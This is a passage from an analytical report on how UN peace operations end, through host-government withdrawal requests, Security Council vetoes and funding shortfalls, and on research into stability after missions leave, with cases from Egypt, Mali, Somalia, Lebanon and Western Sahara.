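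Many people blamed U Thant for withdrawing UNEF. Some governments that had sent troops thought the decision belonged to the Security Council or the General Assembly. Israel's delegate had warned in 1956 that Egypt could prepare for war behind the force and then dismiss it. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister in 1967, compared the UN presence to an umbrella taken away as soon as it rains, although he accepted that U Thant had acted in good faith, according to JTA's *U.N. Secretary General Takes Issue with Eban on Withdrawal of U.N.E.F*.

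U Thant defended himself in the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) by pointing out that he had consulted the committee that could have asked for an Assembly session, and it had not done so. Egyptian soldiers had begun taking over UN posts before the formal request arrived. Two contributing governments soon said they would withdraw their contingents, and only about 1,800 lightly armed soldiers were available to watch 295 miles of line, or about six a mile. He also argued that the "task" of November 1956 was to supervise the end of that year's fighting, and that Egypt had promised nothing about the force's later job as a buffer, which dated from February 1957.

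U Thant had the stronger legal argument. Even Hammarskjöld's memorandum calls Egypt's right to request a withdrawal "undisputed", and claims only that Egypt would break an agreement by forcing a withdrawal too early. A vote in the Assembly could have put Egypt in breach, but it would not have returned the soldiers to their posts. U Thant's speed is harder to defend. He answered in about seven hours and left for Cairo four days later, when he had little bargaining power left.

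Israel could have made the force less dependent on Nasser's consent by accepting troops on its own side of the line, as the Assembly had wanted. It never did, and it refused again when U Thant raised the idea on the morning of 18 May.

### Mali, 2023

The UN mission in Mali, MINUSMA, deployed in 2013 after separatist and jihadist groups had seized the north. Officers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 and then brought in fighters from Wagner, a Russian private military company. In May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that Malian troops and foreign military personnel had killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in 2022.

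On 16 June Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, told the Council that the mission had to leave without delay. Council members had been working on a renewal, and Guterres had earlier given them options ranging from adding troops to replacing the force with a civilian mission. Two weeks after Diop's speech, they unanimously adopted Resolution 2690, which ended the mandate and gave the mission until 31 December to leave. Guterres called a six-month exit on that scale "unprecedented", according to Newsday's *UN convoy stretching 9 kilometers ends harrowing trip in Mali*.

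The mission had 13 bases, several of them in the desert, days from the capital by road. By late August nearly 1,100 peacekeepers had gone home. Africanews' *Mali* (2023) reported that El-Ghassim Wane, the head of the mission, told the Council that the convoys of several hundred lorries were vulnerable because they were long and had far to go. An attack had already wounded four peacekeepers leaving Ber, near Timbuktu. Wane expected the second phase, in which the mission had to abandon six more bases by mid-December, to be "incredibly difficult".

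The Malian government wanted MINUSMA to leave but made its withdrawal harder. From 24 September, 200 trucks stood in Gao without permission to drive north and collect equipment from the camps at Tessalit, Aguelhok and Kidal. According to a MINUSMA statement, the mission instead destroyed or disabled sensitive equipment at the camps. By the end of October, four months into the withdrawal, it had closed eight bases and moved out almost 6,000 people.

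The government also refused flights to take staff and equipment out of Kidal, so about 800 people left by road on 31 October in a column nine kilometres long, according to UN News' *Mali*. The journey of nearly 350 kilometres to Gao took eight days. MINUSMA's *Note to Correspondents* reports that six homemade bombs exploded or were found along the route and that 37 peacekeepers needed medical attention. The mission closed on schedule on 31 December.

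Part of the danger came from the contest over the camps the UN was vacating. Northern rebels had signed a peace agreement with the government in 2015 and still controlled Kidal. They objected to the army taking over UN bases in areas they held, while the government regarded every base as its own. The UN could either hand a camp to the army and appear to take sides, or leave it empty for whoever arrived first.

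The army and the rebels fought around Ber in August as the peacekeepers were leaving. Rebels moved into the Kidal camp on the day the UN left, and the army and Wagner captured the town two weeks later. Mali's leaders may have held back the trucks so that the peacekeepers would stay in the northern camps until the army could get there. In any case, the order in which the UN closed its bases helped determine where the two sides fought next.

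### Somalia, 2024 to 2026

Somalia's UN political mission had about 360 members, who advised the government on elections, justice and the reform of its security forces. On 8 May 2024 the Council received a letter from the Somali foreign minister asking it to close the mission when the mandate expired in October. Hiiraan Online (2024) quoted the minister as saying it was time for "the next phase of our partnership". Three UN officials told Reuters that the letter took the mission by surprise (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

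Guterres may have been less surprised, because Somalia's president had discussed a transition with him by telephone on 29 April, according to a second letter that reached the Council two days later. That letter asked for a "clear end state" and accepted that the transition would be complex and proceed in "distinct stages", according to Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2024). On 16 May the Council told Guterres to work out the details with the government.

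The government then proposed a two-year handover with a review after the first year, according to Security Council Report's *October 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The Council largely agreed, and in Resolution 2753 it set a first phase ending on 31 October 2025 and stated its intention to close the mission a year later. The first phase covered the work that Somali institutions and UN agencies were best able to take over.

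OIOS gives the UN some credit for the move away from an abrupt closure, but the second letter suggests that the government was open to a phased withdrawal before formal talks began. The UN probably influenced the length of the transition more than the decision to have one.

The UN political mission in Somalia closed on 31 October 2026 (Anews, *UN political mission in Somalia closes after more than 3 decades*, 2026). Guterres acknowledged that serious political and security problems remained. Britain had looked into a successor mission, but without the government's support it had little chance of getting one, according to Security Council Report. The closing date was in practice a fixed end date that the host had proposed, and the Council did not tie it to any measure of Somalia's progress.

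The UN could leave Somalia far more easily than Mali because it had a few hundred civilians to move and no chain of desert bases. Somalia's government ended the UN's political advice but kept the foreign soldiers. Xinhua's *UN political mission in Somalia to cease operations* (2026) noted that the closure did not affect the separate African Union force fighting the jihadist group al-Shabaab. That force could have up to 11,826 soldiers and police, according to Zawya's *UN extends African Union Somalia mission amid funding concerns*.

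### Sudan and Iraq

Two other political missions closed at their hosts' request in the same period. The mission in Sudan began in 2020, when a partly civilian government asked for help with a transition to democracy. The army seized power in a coup in 2021 and went to war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces in April 2023. That November the military government told the UN to end the mission immediately. The Security Council ended it within about two weeks and allowed three months for winding down. The transition had already collapsed, so the mission's goals had no bearing on when it closed.

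In May 2024, Iraq's government asked the UN to close its mission there, opened in 2003, by the end of 2025. The Security Council agreed that month, and the mission closed on schedule. Iraq had an elected government and its own oil income, and it gave the UN more than a year and a half to prepare. Even so, UN staff who answered the OIOS survey complained that the organisation was slow to choose an agency to lead the remaining work.

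### South Sudan, where consent continues without cooperation

A government can also let a mission stay but stop it from working. Early in 2026 South Sudan reportedly ordered peacekeepers out of three counties in Jonglei State, where its army was about to attack opposition forces. In February the United States warned the Council that "any further non-cooperation" would threaten the mission's viability.

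Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, later said that the mission had recorded more than 480 incidents of obstruction between October and March, or two to three a day. The total includes incidents as different as blocked patrols, cancelled flights and the forced closure of bases. In April 2026 the Council cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 12,000 by 13 votes to none, as AP's *UN votes to cut the peacekeeping force in South Sudan* (2026) reported. China and Russia abstained, and Russia's delegate argued that the mission needed enough troops for any emergency.

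Waltz presented the cut as a return to basic tasks. It can be defended on cost, because soldiers who cannot leave their base protect few people beyond it. But it makes little sense as a penalty for obstruction. A government that closes counties to peacekeepers before an offensive presumably wants fewer of them, so the Council's cut of 5,000 probably suits it. The people who lose protection are mostly civilians in places such as Jonglei, who were not responsible for the obstruction.

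### Judging a government that can expel the judge

Exit benchmarks usually cover the host government's conduct, including its police, courts and treatment of opponents. The mission reports on that conduct, and the government decides whether the mission can stay. A government that expects a bad report can expel the mission or keep peacekeepers away from the places where the report would be worst. The number of recorded attacks in a county may well fall if patrols cannot get there to record them.

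The risk of expulsion also gives a mission a reason to soften its reports. Suppose a mission that writes mildly has a 5% chance of expulsion each year, and one that writes frankly has a 20% chance. The mild mission has a 77% chance of remaining after five years, and the frank one has a 33% chance. The mild mission's leaders may believe that they protect more people by staying, and they may be right. But the Council would then be relying on reports softened to avoid expulsion when it decides whether the mission should end.

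Mali's demand came five weeks after the report on Moura, and the government had expelled the mission's human rights chief that February. The junta had grievances besides the mission's human rights reporting, including its failure to stop the jihadists, and it had Wagner to replace some of what the mission provided. Chen (2026) observes in *Recommandations pour l'avenir du maintien de la paix* that over the past decade host governments have gradually turned from the UN to regional forces, ad hoc coalitions and private military companies. A government with such an alternative loses less by expelling peacekeepers, and it can usually find one that will not publish reports on its army.

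Basing the assessors outside the host state solves only part of the problem, because the government can still deny them access. In October 2023 the UN Human Rights Council created a fact-finding mission on Sudan. Sudan's government could not expel the mission but refused to let it in, so its investigators have had to work largely from interviews in neighbouring countries. They can still document atrocities this way, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a district's police are ready to work alone.

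### When a government is right to end a mission

This does not mean the UN should find ways around consent. A mission that stays because its staff think the country is not ready is in much the same position as the administrators of Kosovo or Bosnia, but without their legal authority to govern. Iraqis elected the government that asked the UN to go. Somalia's leaders had been raising the subject in the Council for two years, and the UN had done little to prepare. A country may also reasonably prefer to run its own affairs, even if foreigners think they could be run better.

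Governments would also be less willing to accept a mission if they could not end it. Egypt delayed the first UN force in 1956 until it was satisfied about its right to send the troops away, and Hammarskjöld believed further delay might lead Egypt to refuse the force. If the UN had insisted on a veto over withdrawal, there might have been no force on Egypt's border with Israel for the ten fairly quiet years before 1967.

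The argument from self-government is weakened by the fact that the government giving or withdrawing consent may not represent the people who depend on the mission. Mali's demand came from officers who had seized power, and Sudan's from one side in a civil war. Somalia's was better founded but still disputed. Puntland, one of the country's regional states, had stopped recognising the federal government five weeks before the letter. One critic wrote in WardheerNews' *Letter to the UN Security Council President* (2024) that the request did not represent Somalia's "collective will". OIOS found that during the transition the mission could only keep regional governments and civic groups informed, not involve them in its planning.

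The Security Council is badly placed to judge which requests for withdrawal are justified. It has no agreed test for whether a government represents its people, and its permanent members would apply any such test to favor their allies. Accepting every request is a crude rule, but it at least spares peacekeepers from having to occupy a country, and the Council can still negotiate how quickly they leave.

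### Do agreements on staged exit help?

The time that governments allowed varied enormously.

| Host | Request to leave | Mission gone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 18 May 1967 | 17 June 1967 | 1 month |
| Sudan | November 2023 | end of February 2024 | about 3 months |
| Mali | 16 June 2023 | 31 December 2023 | 6½ months |
| Iraq | May 2024 | 31 December 2025 | about 20 months |
| Somalia | 8 May 2024 | 31 October 2026 | nearly 30 months |

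How far each government still wanted to work with the UN explains the differences in departure time better than the size of the mission does. Sudan's small civilian mission had half as long to leave as Mali's large peacekeeping force. This also makes it hard to credit the agreements themselves for the longer exits. Iraq and Somalia negotiated long exits because they were on reasonable terms with the UN, and they would probably have allowed an orderly departure under a looser arrangement too.

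An agreement can still help if the parties are willing to keep it. Somalia's agreement had a joint committee, a list of functions to hand over and a known last day, but it did not guarantee good planning. According to OIOS, headquarters was slow to approve the formal planning instructions, some staff treated them as a "checklist exercise", and the first phase showed no sign of the fundraising strategy that the plans called for.

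The UN would gain most from agreeing on the terms of departure before a quarrel starts, ideally when the mission first deploys. The host could promise to give a year's notice, allow flights and road access until the last base closes, and follow an agreed rule on who takes over each camp. A government as hostile as Mali's might ignore all of these promises, and the UN could not expect a quick result from taking it to court. But a government that depends on other outside help risks losing that help if it breaks them. Somalia, for example, still needed the African Union's soldiers, who relied on the UN for much of their food, fuel and transport.

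## How Security Council votes and money shortages end missions

Although a host government can make a mission leave, the Security Council can also end one that the host wants to keep. In the autumn of 2026 Lebanon's president and prime minister told UN peacekeeping chief Jean-Pierre Lacroix that they feared a "security vacuum" once the UN force on the border with Israel stopped work at the end of the year, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of 'security vacuum' as Blue Helmets leave Lebanon* (2026). The Council had set that date under the threat of an American veto. Elsewhere it has kept missions open, but member states have not paid for all of the soldiers in them.

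### How a renewal works

When a mandate is about to expire, one Council member, known as the penholder, drafts the resolution that would renew it. The role is informal and usually stays with the same country for years. For example, France drafts the texts on the Central African Republic, and the United States drafts those on Western Sahara.

A member that dislikes part of a draft can propose an amendment, which needs nine votes and no veto, just as a resolution does. Members vote on amendments before they vote on the draft, as Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution Renewing MINURSO's Mandate* (2024) explained when Algeria proposed two for Western Sahara. Both failed, and Algeria then refused to take part in the vote on the renewal. The procedure favours the penholder, whose wording stays in the draft unless someone else can find nine votes to change it. A permanent member has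 more leverage than an amendment gives, because it can threaten to block the whole resolution.

In 2009 Russia ended the UN mission in Georgia by carrying out its threat to veto an extension of the mandate, which was about to lapse. The UN mission in Kosovo has an open-ended mandate, so a Russian veto of a resolution to close it would keep it open.

### Macedonia and Georgia

In early 1999 about 1,000 UN soldiers were watching Macedonia's borders with Yugoslavia and Albania. They belonged to the first UN force sent to keep a war from starting. In January Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. China broke off relations with Macedonia, and on 25 February it vetoed a six-month extension of the force's mandate. Thirteen members voted for the extension and Russia abstained. The mandate expired three days later, less than a month before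 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

China's delegate said that Macedonia had become stable and that other regions, especially Africa, needed the UN's limited resources more. The delegate did not give Taiwan as a reason, but hardly anyone took the stated reasons to be the real motive. The argument was still respectable, since a preventive force is meant to keep borders quiet. A permanent member that wants to end a mission for other reasons can usually find some evidence of progress to cite.

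The mission in Georgia had monitored a ceasefire between the government and the breakaway region of Abkhazia since 1993. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia as an independent state, and the Council could no longer agree on whose territory the observers were in. On 15 June 2009 Western members proposed extending the mission for two weeks to allow more talks. Ten members voted for the draft and four abstained, but Russia vetoed it because it referred to an earlier resolution affirming Georgia's territorial integrity.

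The mandate ran out that night, and about 130 military observers had to leave. The war had already shown that they could not keep the peace, so there was a reasonable case for closing or redesigning the mission. But Russia objected because of Abkhazia's status, and better work by the observers would not have changed that. The European Union has had its own monitors in Georgia since October 2008, but the Abkhaz authorities do not let them into Abkhazia.

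A mission can survive a veto. In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia because it wanted to protect peacekeepers from prosecution by the new International Criminal Court. The Council kept the mission going with two short extensions, granted a one-year exemption from the court in July, and then renewed the mandate until the mission's planned end in December. The other members could give Washington what it wanted, but they could not change Macedonia's foreign policy to satisfy China, and Western governments would not give up Georgia's claim to Abkhazia to keep the observers there.

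### Lebanon and Hudaydah

The threat of a veto can be enough to end a mission. UN peacekeepers have been in southern Lebanon since 1978, and in August 2025 most Council members seemed to want their departure to depend on conditions on the ground, but the United States insisted on a fixed date. Security Council Report's *UN Peace Operations at a Crossroads* (2026) describes the compromise as an unusually long final term of 16 months. Resolution 2790, which the Council adopted on 28 August, ends the force's operations on 31 December 2026 and then gives it a year to withdraw.

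Washington had the stronger position because only it could accept an immediate closure. The others got more time but gave up the conditions. The vote was unanimous, so a count of vetoes would leave out one of the clearest cases of a permanent member ending a mission.

In July 2025 the United States also argued for closing the small UN mission in Hudaydah, a Yemeni port on the Red Sea. Since 2019 the mission had monitored a ceasefire there between Yemen's government and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the city. In January 2026 the Council renewed its mandate for the last time, to 31 March, and asked for a plan to transfer its tasks to the UN's special envoy for Yemen. Tammy Bruce, speaking for the United States, said the Council "must adapt or end missions if conditions on the ground are not tolerable". The United States had a better case here than in Lebanon, because the Houthis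 had detained dozens of UN staff in the areas they held.

A threatened veto can also change what a mission does without ending it. In October 2025 the Council renewed its mission in Colombia but removed several of its tasks. According to the UN summary of the meeting, Russia's delegate said the veto threat reflected "just bilateral differences between Washington and the country". Russia had reasons to embarrass the United States, but relations between the American and Colombian presidents were very bad at the time.

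### Western Sahara

The UN mission in Western Sahara began in 1991 with a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The people of the territory were to choose in a referendum between independence and joining Morocco. The two sides never agreed on who could vote, and the referendum was never held.

The Council kept renewing the mandate, though not unanimously since 2017, as Security Council Report (2025) noted. On 31 October 2025 it renewed it by 11 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to the UN's *Resolution 2797 (2025)*. The United States drafted the text, which took Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks and asked for a strategic review of the mission within six months. Russia considered the first draft unbalanced but abstained on the final one to give the peace process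 "another chance", as Swissinfo's *Rusia no vetó resolución sobre Sáhara* reported.

On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed a resolution calling autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution". Eleven members voted for it, but Russia, which had abstained a year earlier, vetoed it. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* reported that the draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission in April 2027 and created a political mission with no referendum to prepare. The Standard's *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* described it as a one-year extension with a smaller military component and a new name. Under both accounts, the UN would have stayed in some form.

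Russia then proposed a plain one-year renewal. It received three votes in favor, with eleven abstentions and the United States against, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The draft was six votes short, so it would have failed even without the American vote, which some early accounts called a veto. The mandate expired at midnight on 31 October, after 35 years.

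Russia and the United States had both proposed keeping the UN in Western Sahara, but the mission closed because each preferred no mission to one on the other's terms. Under an open-ended mandate, the same votes would have left the mission unchanged, roughly as Russia's draft proposed.

The mission's record was poor enough to justify closing it much earlier. Fighting had resumed in 2020, and Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) attributed the mission's limited ability to carry out its mandate to the length of the conflict and the intransigence of the parties. But the Council had known for decades that the referendum was stalled and had renewed the mandate anyway. The mission ended when two permanent members could no longer agree on wording about sovereignty.

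| Mission | Last decision in the Council | Time until the mandate ended |
|---|---|---|
| Macedonia | China vetoed a renewal, 25 February 1999 | 3 days |
| Georgia | Russia vetoed a renewal, 15 June 2009 | hours |
| Lebanon | unanimous final renewal, 28 August 2025 | 16 months |
| Hudaydah | final renewal, January 2026 | about 2 months |
| Western Sahara | two drafts failed, 30 October 2026 | 1 day |

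The Council set an end date for the Lebanon mission without regard to conditions, but it left time to plan. When the Council fails to renew a mandate, the mission has almost none, because members usually negotiate until the mandate's last days and staff cannot close a mission they expect the Council to extend.

### Shrinking a mission without a vote

A mission can also lose much of its strength while its mandate remains in force, because it can spend only the money it receives. Each member state owes a compulsory share of the peacekeeping budget, called its assessed contribution, and the American share is about 27 per cent. The UN can demand unpaid contributions, known as arrears, but cannot easily collect them.

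UN peacekeeping began its budget year in July 2025 with $2 billion less than the $5.6 billion it had expected, according to The National. The UN told its missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home about a quarter of their soldiers and police. Security Council Report attributes most of the arrears to the United States.

The cut in personnel was larger than the cut in spending, probably because many of a mission's costs do not fall when soldiers leave. If 60 per cent of a budget varies with the number of personnel, sending a quarter of them home saves 15 per cent of the budget. The mission still has to maintain its remaining bases and aircraft, with fewer people to use them.

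Some of the non-payment was deliberate. The Trump administration cancelled part of the money that the US Congress had approved for the UN, citing "mission failures". The cuts acted partly like a veto, but the United States did not have to defend them in a Council vote, and they also affected missions it had agreed to keep. The penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member keeps its Security Council veto however much it owes.

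By early 2026 the UN expected to run out of cash in July unless members paid, and Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said in February that the United States would soon make a first payment. The UN was still operating in November, when Liberia's ambassador again urged members to pay in full and on time, as Africanews reported.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 78,633 personnel deployed in UN and non-UN missions at the end of 2025, the fewest since 2000. The total had fallen by 17 per cent in a year, and was down from 160,505 in 2016.

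Over the same nine years, personnel fell by 51 per cent but the number of missions fell by only 5 per cent, from 61 to 58, so the average mission shrank from about 2,600 people to about 1,400. Non-payment accounts for only some of that. Very large missions in Darfur and Mali also closed, and several of the missions open in 2025 were small. Still, a list of open missions gives a poor idea of how much peacekeeping is going on.

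### The Central African Republic

In the Central African Republic, a shortage of money is hard to separate from a planned exit. The UN mission there began in 2014, after a rebel coalition overthrew the president and fighting with rival militias led to massacres. In November 2025, according to Al Jazeera, the United States wanted to renew the mission's mandate for no more than six months or cut its troops more deeply. The Council renewed the mandate for a year, and the United States abstained.

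Between January and June 2026 the mission closed 21 bases and three field offices. Its head, Valentine Rugwabiza, told the Council that the bases were in areas that had become stable and that closing them had also saved money, according to the UN's *Security Gains in Central African Republic Must Translate to Political, Economic Success*. Speaking about peacekeeping in general in April, Lacroix had warned that base closures and reduced air support were "creating blind spots" and slowing deployment to places where violence broke out, allAfrica reported.

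Both accounts may be accurate. A mission that has to close bases will sensibly start in the safest districts. There had also been real progress. Eleven of the fourteen armed groups that had signed a 2019 peace agreement had disbanded, according to allAfrica's *L'ONU renouvelle sa mission de paix pour un an*, and more than 1,900 fighters had laid down their arms since July 2025. But the mission needed the savings whether or not 21 districts were ready, so the closures are only weak evidence that those districts were ready.

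Closing the wrong base could put many civilians in danger. On 30 June armed groups took Am Dafock, a town on the Sudanese border, in an attack that killed 29 people. About 17,500 residents fled to the area around a UN base, where the attackers wounded six peacekeepers.

The troop ceiling of 12,000 that the Council set in November 2026 did not require any soldiers to leave, because only about 10,000 were there. The shortage of money had apparently already cut the force by more than the new ceiling would have. The police ceiling also seems to have fallen, to 2,265. Press reports said the Council had "maintained" that figure, but Agence Afrique (2025) had given the previous ceiling as 2,999.

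The renewal, Resolution 2836, set no date for a final departure, according to Agence Afrique (2026). The United States voted in favour this time, although it had said in June that the mission "cannot remain" there forever. Washington evidently found it easier to support a smaller mission with a plan to hand over its tasks, and the Central African government also wanted a gradual handover. Liberia's ambassador, speaking for three African members, warned that national institutions would need money to take over the tasks and keep carrying them out.

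### Ineffective missions and the "security vacuum"

The United States argues that the Council should close missions that do not achieve their purpose rather than keep paying for them. After the Western Sahara vote, Waltz said that UN officials had been telling members for thirty years that the referendum could not go ahead. A long mission can also make a conflict comfortable enough for the parties to leave it unsettled. When the UN is $2 billion short, every mission it keeps leaves less cash for the others.

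Cost is a weak argument for closing the smallest missions. The mission in Western Sahara had 155 military personnel and a budget of $62 million, about 1 per cent of what UN peacekeeping had expected to raise in 2025. The force in Lebanon costs several times more. It also failed to prevent wars in 2006 and 2024, and Israel has long complained that it did not stop Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, from building up weapons near the border.

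Lacroix's warning of a vacuum concerns the force's smaller tasks: carrying messages between the Lebanese and Israeli armies, recording violations and helping aid convoys get through. He estimated that about 10,000 people still lived between the border line the UN drew in 2000 and the forward line Israel has set up inside Lebanon, and they depend heavily on the force for access to aid. Around 7,500 peacekeepers were still there in early November 2026. In June, Guterres had given the Council options for a successor to the force, but members had not agreed on one.

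Lacroix has a stake in his warning because he runs the department that would lose the mission. But Lebanon's leaders share his concern, and the warning could hold even if the force did its main job poorly. To justify closing a mission, the United States would have to show that the mission's remaining work is not worth the cost or that someone else can do it. That case is easier to make for Hudaydah, where an envoy's office could take over, than for southern Lebanon.

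The United States has not been consistent about how to judge a mission's effectiveness. It has asked for strategic reviews and benchmarks, including for Abyei, but in Lebanon it insisted on an end date, although other Council members preferred conditions for withdrawal.

### Regular renewal as a safeguard

Mandates that expire unless renewed should prevent endless missions, but they have not worked very well. The Council renewed the mission in Western Sahara for 35 years and has renewed the one in Cyprus since 1964. Members tend to keep renewing a mission until a permanent member cares enough to object.

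Every renewal also gives each of the five permanent members a chance to end the mission for reasons of its own. If each had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing any annual renewal over an unrelated quarrel, independently of the others, the mission's chance of surviving ten renewals would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The real risk has been much lower, since the Council has renewed mandates hundreds of times and vetoes have rarely ended a mission. But the risk rises when the permanent members are on bad terms. Although they vetoed none of the thirteen renewals in 2025, five of the votes were not unanimous.

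An open-ended mandate removes the danger of sudden closure, but it allows a deadlock over ending the mission, as in Kosovo. For an international administration, the deadlock is worse, because the people it governs cannot vote it out. For a mission of a few hundred observers on a ceasefire line, sudden closure is probably worse than staying a year longer than needed.

The Council could write a six-month wind-down period into each mandate. If members failed to agree on a renewal, the mission would continue on its existing terms for six months and then close. A permanent member could still end the mission by blocking its renewal, but the mission would have time to move its staff and hand over its work, and the Council would have time to look for a compromise. The clause would be hard to adopt because it would need the consent of the permanent members and would weaken their last-minute threats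 to block renewals. It would also not help a mission that ran out of money before the wind-down was complete.

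## What happens after peacekeepers leave

A wind-down period would give a mission time to hand over its work, but an orderly handover does not guarantee lasting peace. Researchers understand the effects of ongoing missions much better than the effects of withdrawal, according to After Exit's *About the project*, which introduces an Oxford study of the five years after large missions close. Caplan (2020), in *Assessing the Post Exit Legacies of Peacekeeping*, found that data on some aspects of state capacity after withdrawal are scarce or do not exist.

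### Relapse and slower decline

Relapse is the return of large-scale armed conflict after it has ended. Researchers usually identify it by counting deaths. Some require 1,000 deaths in battle and others only 25 in a calendar year, so a country where fighting kills 300 people can be classified as at war in one dataset and at peace in another.

A country can also stay out of war while its government gets worse. Elections become less fair, the police beat more prisoners, or officers overthrow a president without much fighting. Such decline sometimes leads to war, but often does not. Peacekeepers may deter a rebel group from attacking a town, but they have little power to make an elected president respect the courts.

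### How often civil wars resume

*Breaking the Conflict Trap* (2003), a World Bank study by the economist Paul Collier and his colleagues, estimated that a typical country emerging from civil war had a 44 per cent risk of returning to war within five years. The estimate came from Collier's work with Anke Hoeffler. Officials rounded it up to "half", and Kofi Annan used that figure in 2005 when he asked governments to create the UN Peacebuilding Commission.

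Astri Suhrke and Ingrid Samset traced the number's history in *What's in a Figure?* (2007) and found that Collier and Hoeffler had roughly halved their estimate, while policymakers kept citing the old one. In 2008 Collier, Hoeffler and Måns Söderbom put the risk at about 40 per cent over a decade. Day's figure for the early 2000s is much higher, at nearly 60 per cent within five years. Differences in period and in what counts as a conflict may explain much of the gap.

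The dispute matters for benchmarks because the value of a pass depends heavily on how common relapse is, as in the earlier example of an indicator that 90 per cent of stable countries and 50 per cent of fragile ones would pass.

| Share of conflicts that resume within five years | Average risk per year | Chance that peace will last in a country that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (Day) | 17% | 55% |
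| 44% (Collier and Hoeffler's early estimate) | 11% | 70% |
| 25% (close to their revised estimate) | 6% | 84% |

These rates cover wars with and without peacekeepers, and the UN tends to go to the more difficult ones, so none of the rates describes the countries that the Security Council is considering leaving.

### Whether peacekeeping makes peace last

Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis examined 124 civil wars since 1945 in *International Peacebuilding* (2000). They counted a case as a success only if, two years after the war, the fighting had not resumed and the country had at least minimal political openness. UN operations improved the odds of success, especially missions that combined security with help for civilian institutions.

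Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) estimates how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers after ceasefires in the civil wars of the 1990s. She accounted for peacekeepers usually going where peace was hardest to keep. Even her more cautious estimates implied that their presence cut the risk of another war by more than half. She also interviewed former combatants and officials in Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Bangladesh to find out why.

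Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti doubted that ordinary statistical controls were enough, because the countries that received missions were so different from those that did not. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), they matched each country that had a mission with similar ones that did not, and excluded countries with no reasonable match. Missions that arrived after a war still made peace last longer, but missions sent during a war did not shorten the fighting.

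*Winning the Peace Locally* (Andrea Ruggeri, Han Dorussen and Theodora-Ismene Gizelis, 2017) found that fighting ended sooner in places where peacekeepers deployed, but their effect on whether new fighting broke out was less clear.

In 2021 Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and found strong agreement that peacekeeping reduces violence. Some of the research was Fortna's own, but studies using several datasets and methods support the same conclusion.

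All of this is good evidence for sending peacekeepers but much weaker evidence about withdrawing them, since a mission could keep the peace for ten years without having any lasting effect. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of United Nations Peace Operations* (2008), Sambanis found that the benefits lasted beyond the first years but faded with time, and that missions did more for political participation than for the length of the peace. He thought the missing element was economic growth that could continue without the UN.

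### Studies of withdrawal

Di Salvatore and Ruggeri (2020), in *UN Peace Operations Withdrawals and State Capacity*, followed countries from five years before a mission arrived to five years after it left. They counted a mission as gone once it had fewer than 100 soldiers and police. On average, economic growth, democracy scores, infant mortality and the government's control of territory all improved. But they had at most 16 missions, with wide differences between them, and infant mortality was falling across the developing world anyway. They did not claim that the missions or their withdrawal caused these improvements.

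*What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?* (Meiske and Ruggeri, 2023), a later study of large missions since the Cold War, was less encouraging. It estimated the trend in each indicator during a mission, any jump in the year the mission left, and the trend over the next ten years. The brief draws on 16 operations, according to Challenges Forum's *Improving UN Transitions Based on Empirical Evidence?* (2023).

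| Indicator | During the mission | Year of withdrawal | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | up | no change | down |
| Civil liberties | up | up | down |
| Education | up | up | down |
| Economic output | up | down | up |
| Infant mortality | down | up | down |
| Rule of law | no change | no change | no change |
| Armed conflict | down | no change | no change |

Free elections, women's rights and protection from torture and political killing also declined after the missions left. Armed conflict did not rise significantly, so the typical problem looks more like slow decline than a return to conflict. With so few missions, though, a real increase in conflict could easily go undetected.

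The two studies disagree about democracy, perhaps because the second covers ten years instead of five. A country's democracy score may also stay above its wartime level even after the country loses some of its gains under the mission.

Other researchers have divided Africa into squares about 50 kilometres wide and compared those where peacekeepers were based with those where they were not. *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025), a working paper, used 2,924 squares that had seen either deadly conflict or peacekeepers between 1994 and 2020. Conflict became less likely after peacekeepers arrived, and the reduction lasted. But deaths rose in the long run as peacekeepers withdrew in stages, so violence may have become rarer but more deadly. These results describe the closure of bases better than the closure of missions, because a battalion that leaves one square may only have moved to the next.

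The economic findings conflict too. Using satellite images of lights at night, Zeng found little sign that peacekeepers revived local economies. Cil, Fjelde and colleagues (2025), in *Do the Lights Stay on?*, used similar images for 1994 to 2012 and found that places kept getting brighter after peacekeepers left. They cite an earlier cross-country study by Bernd Beber and others, which found that growth fell sharply once a mission ended. Both results could be true if the capital loses the spending of well-paid foreigners while smaller towns keep their repaired roads. Night lights are also a crude measure, since an oil refinery can light up a poor district.

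### Why leaving can look safer than it is

Peacekeepers leave some countries because the peace looks secure, as in Sierra Leone, and others because the government forces them out, as in Mali. A simple comparison of countries they left with countries where they stayed can therefore be badly misleading.

Suppose there are 100 secure countries and 100 fragile ones. If the mission leaves, the risk of relapse rises from 5 to 10 per cent in a secure country and from 40 to 60 per cent in a fragile one.

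| Where missions leave | Relapses in the 100 countries they left | Relapses in the 100 where they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 secure countries and 20 fragile | 20 | 33 |
| 20 secure countries and 80 fragile | 50 | 12 |

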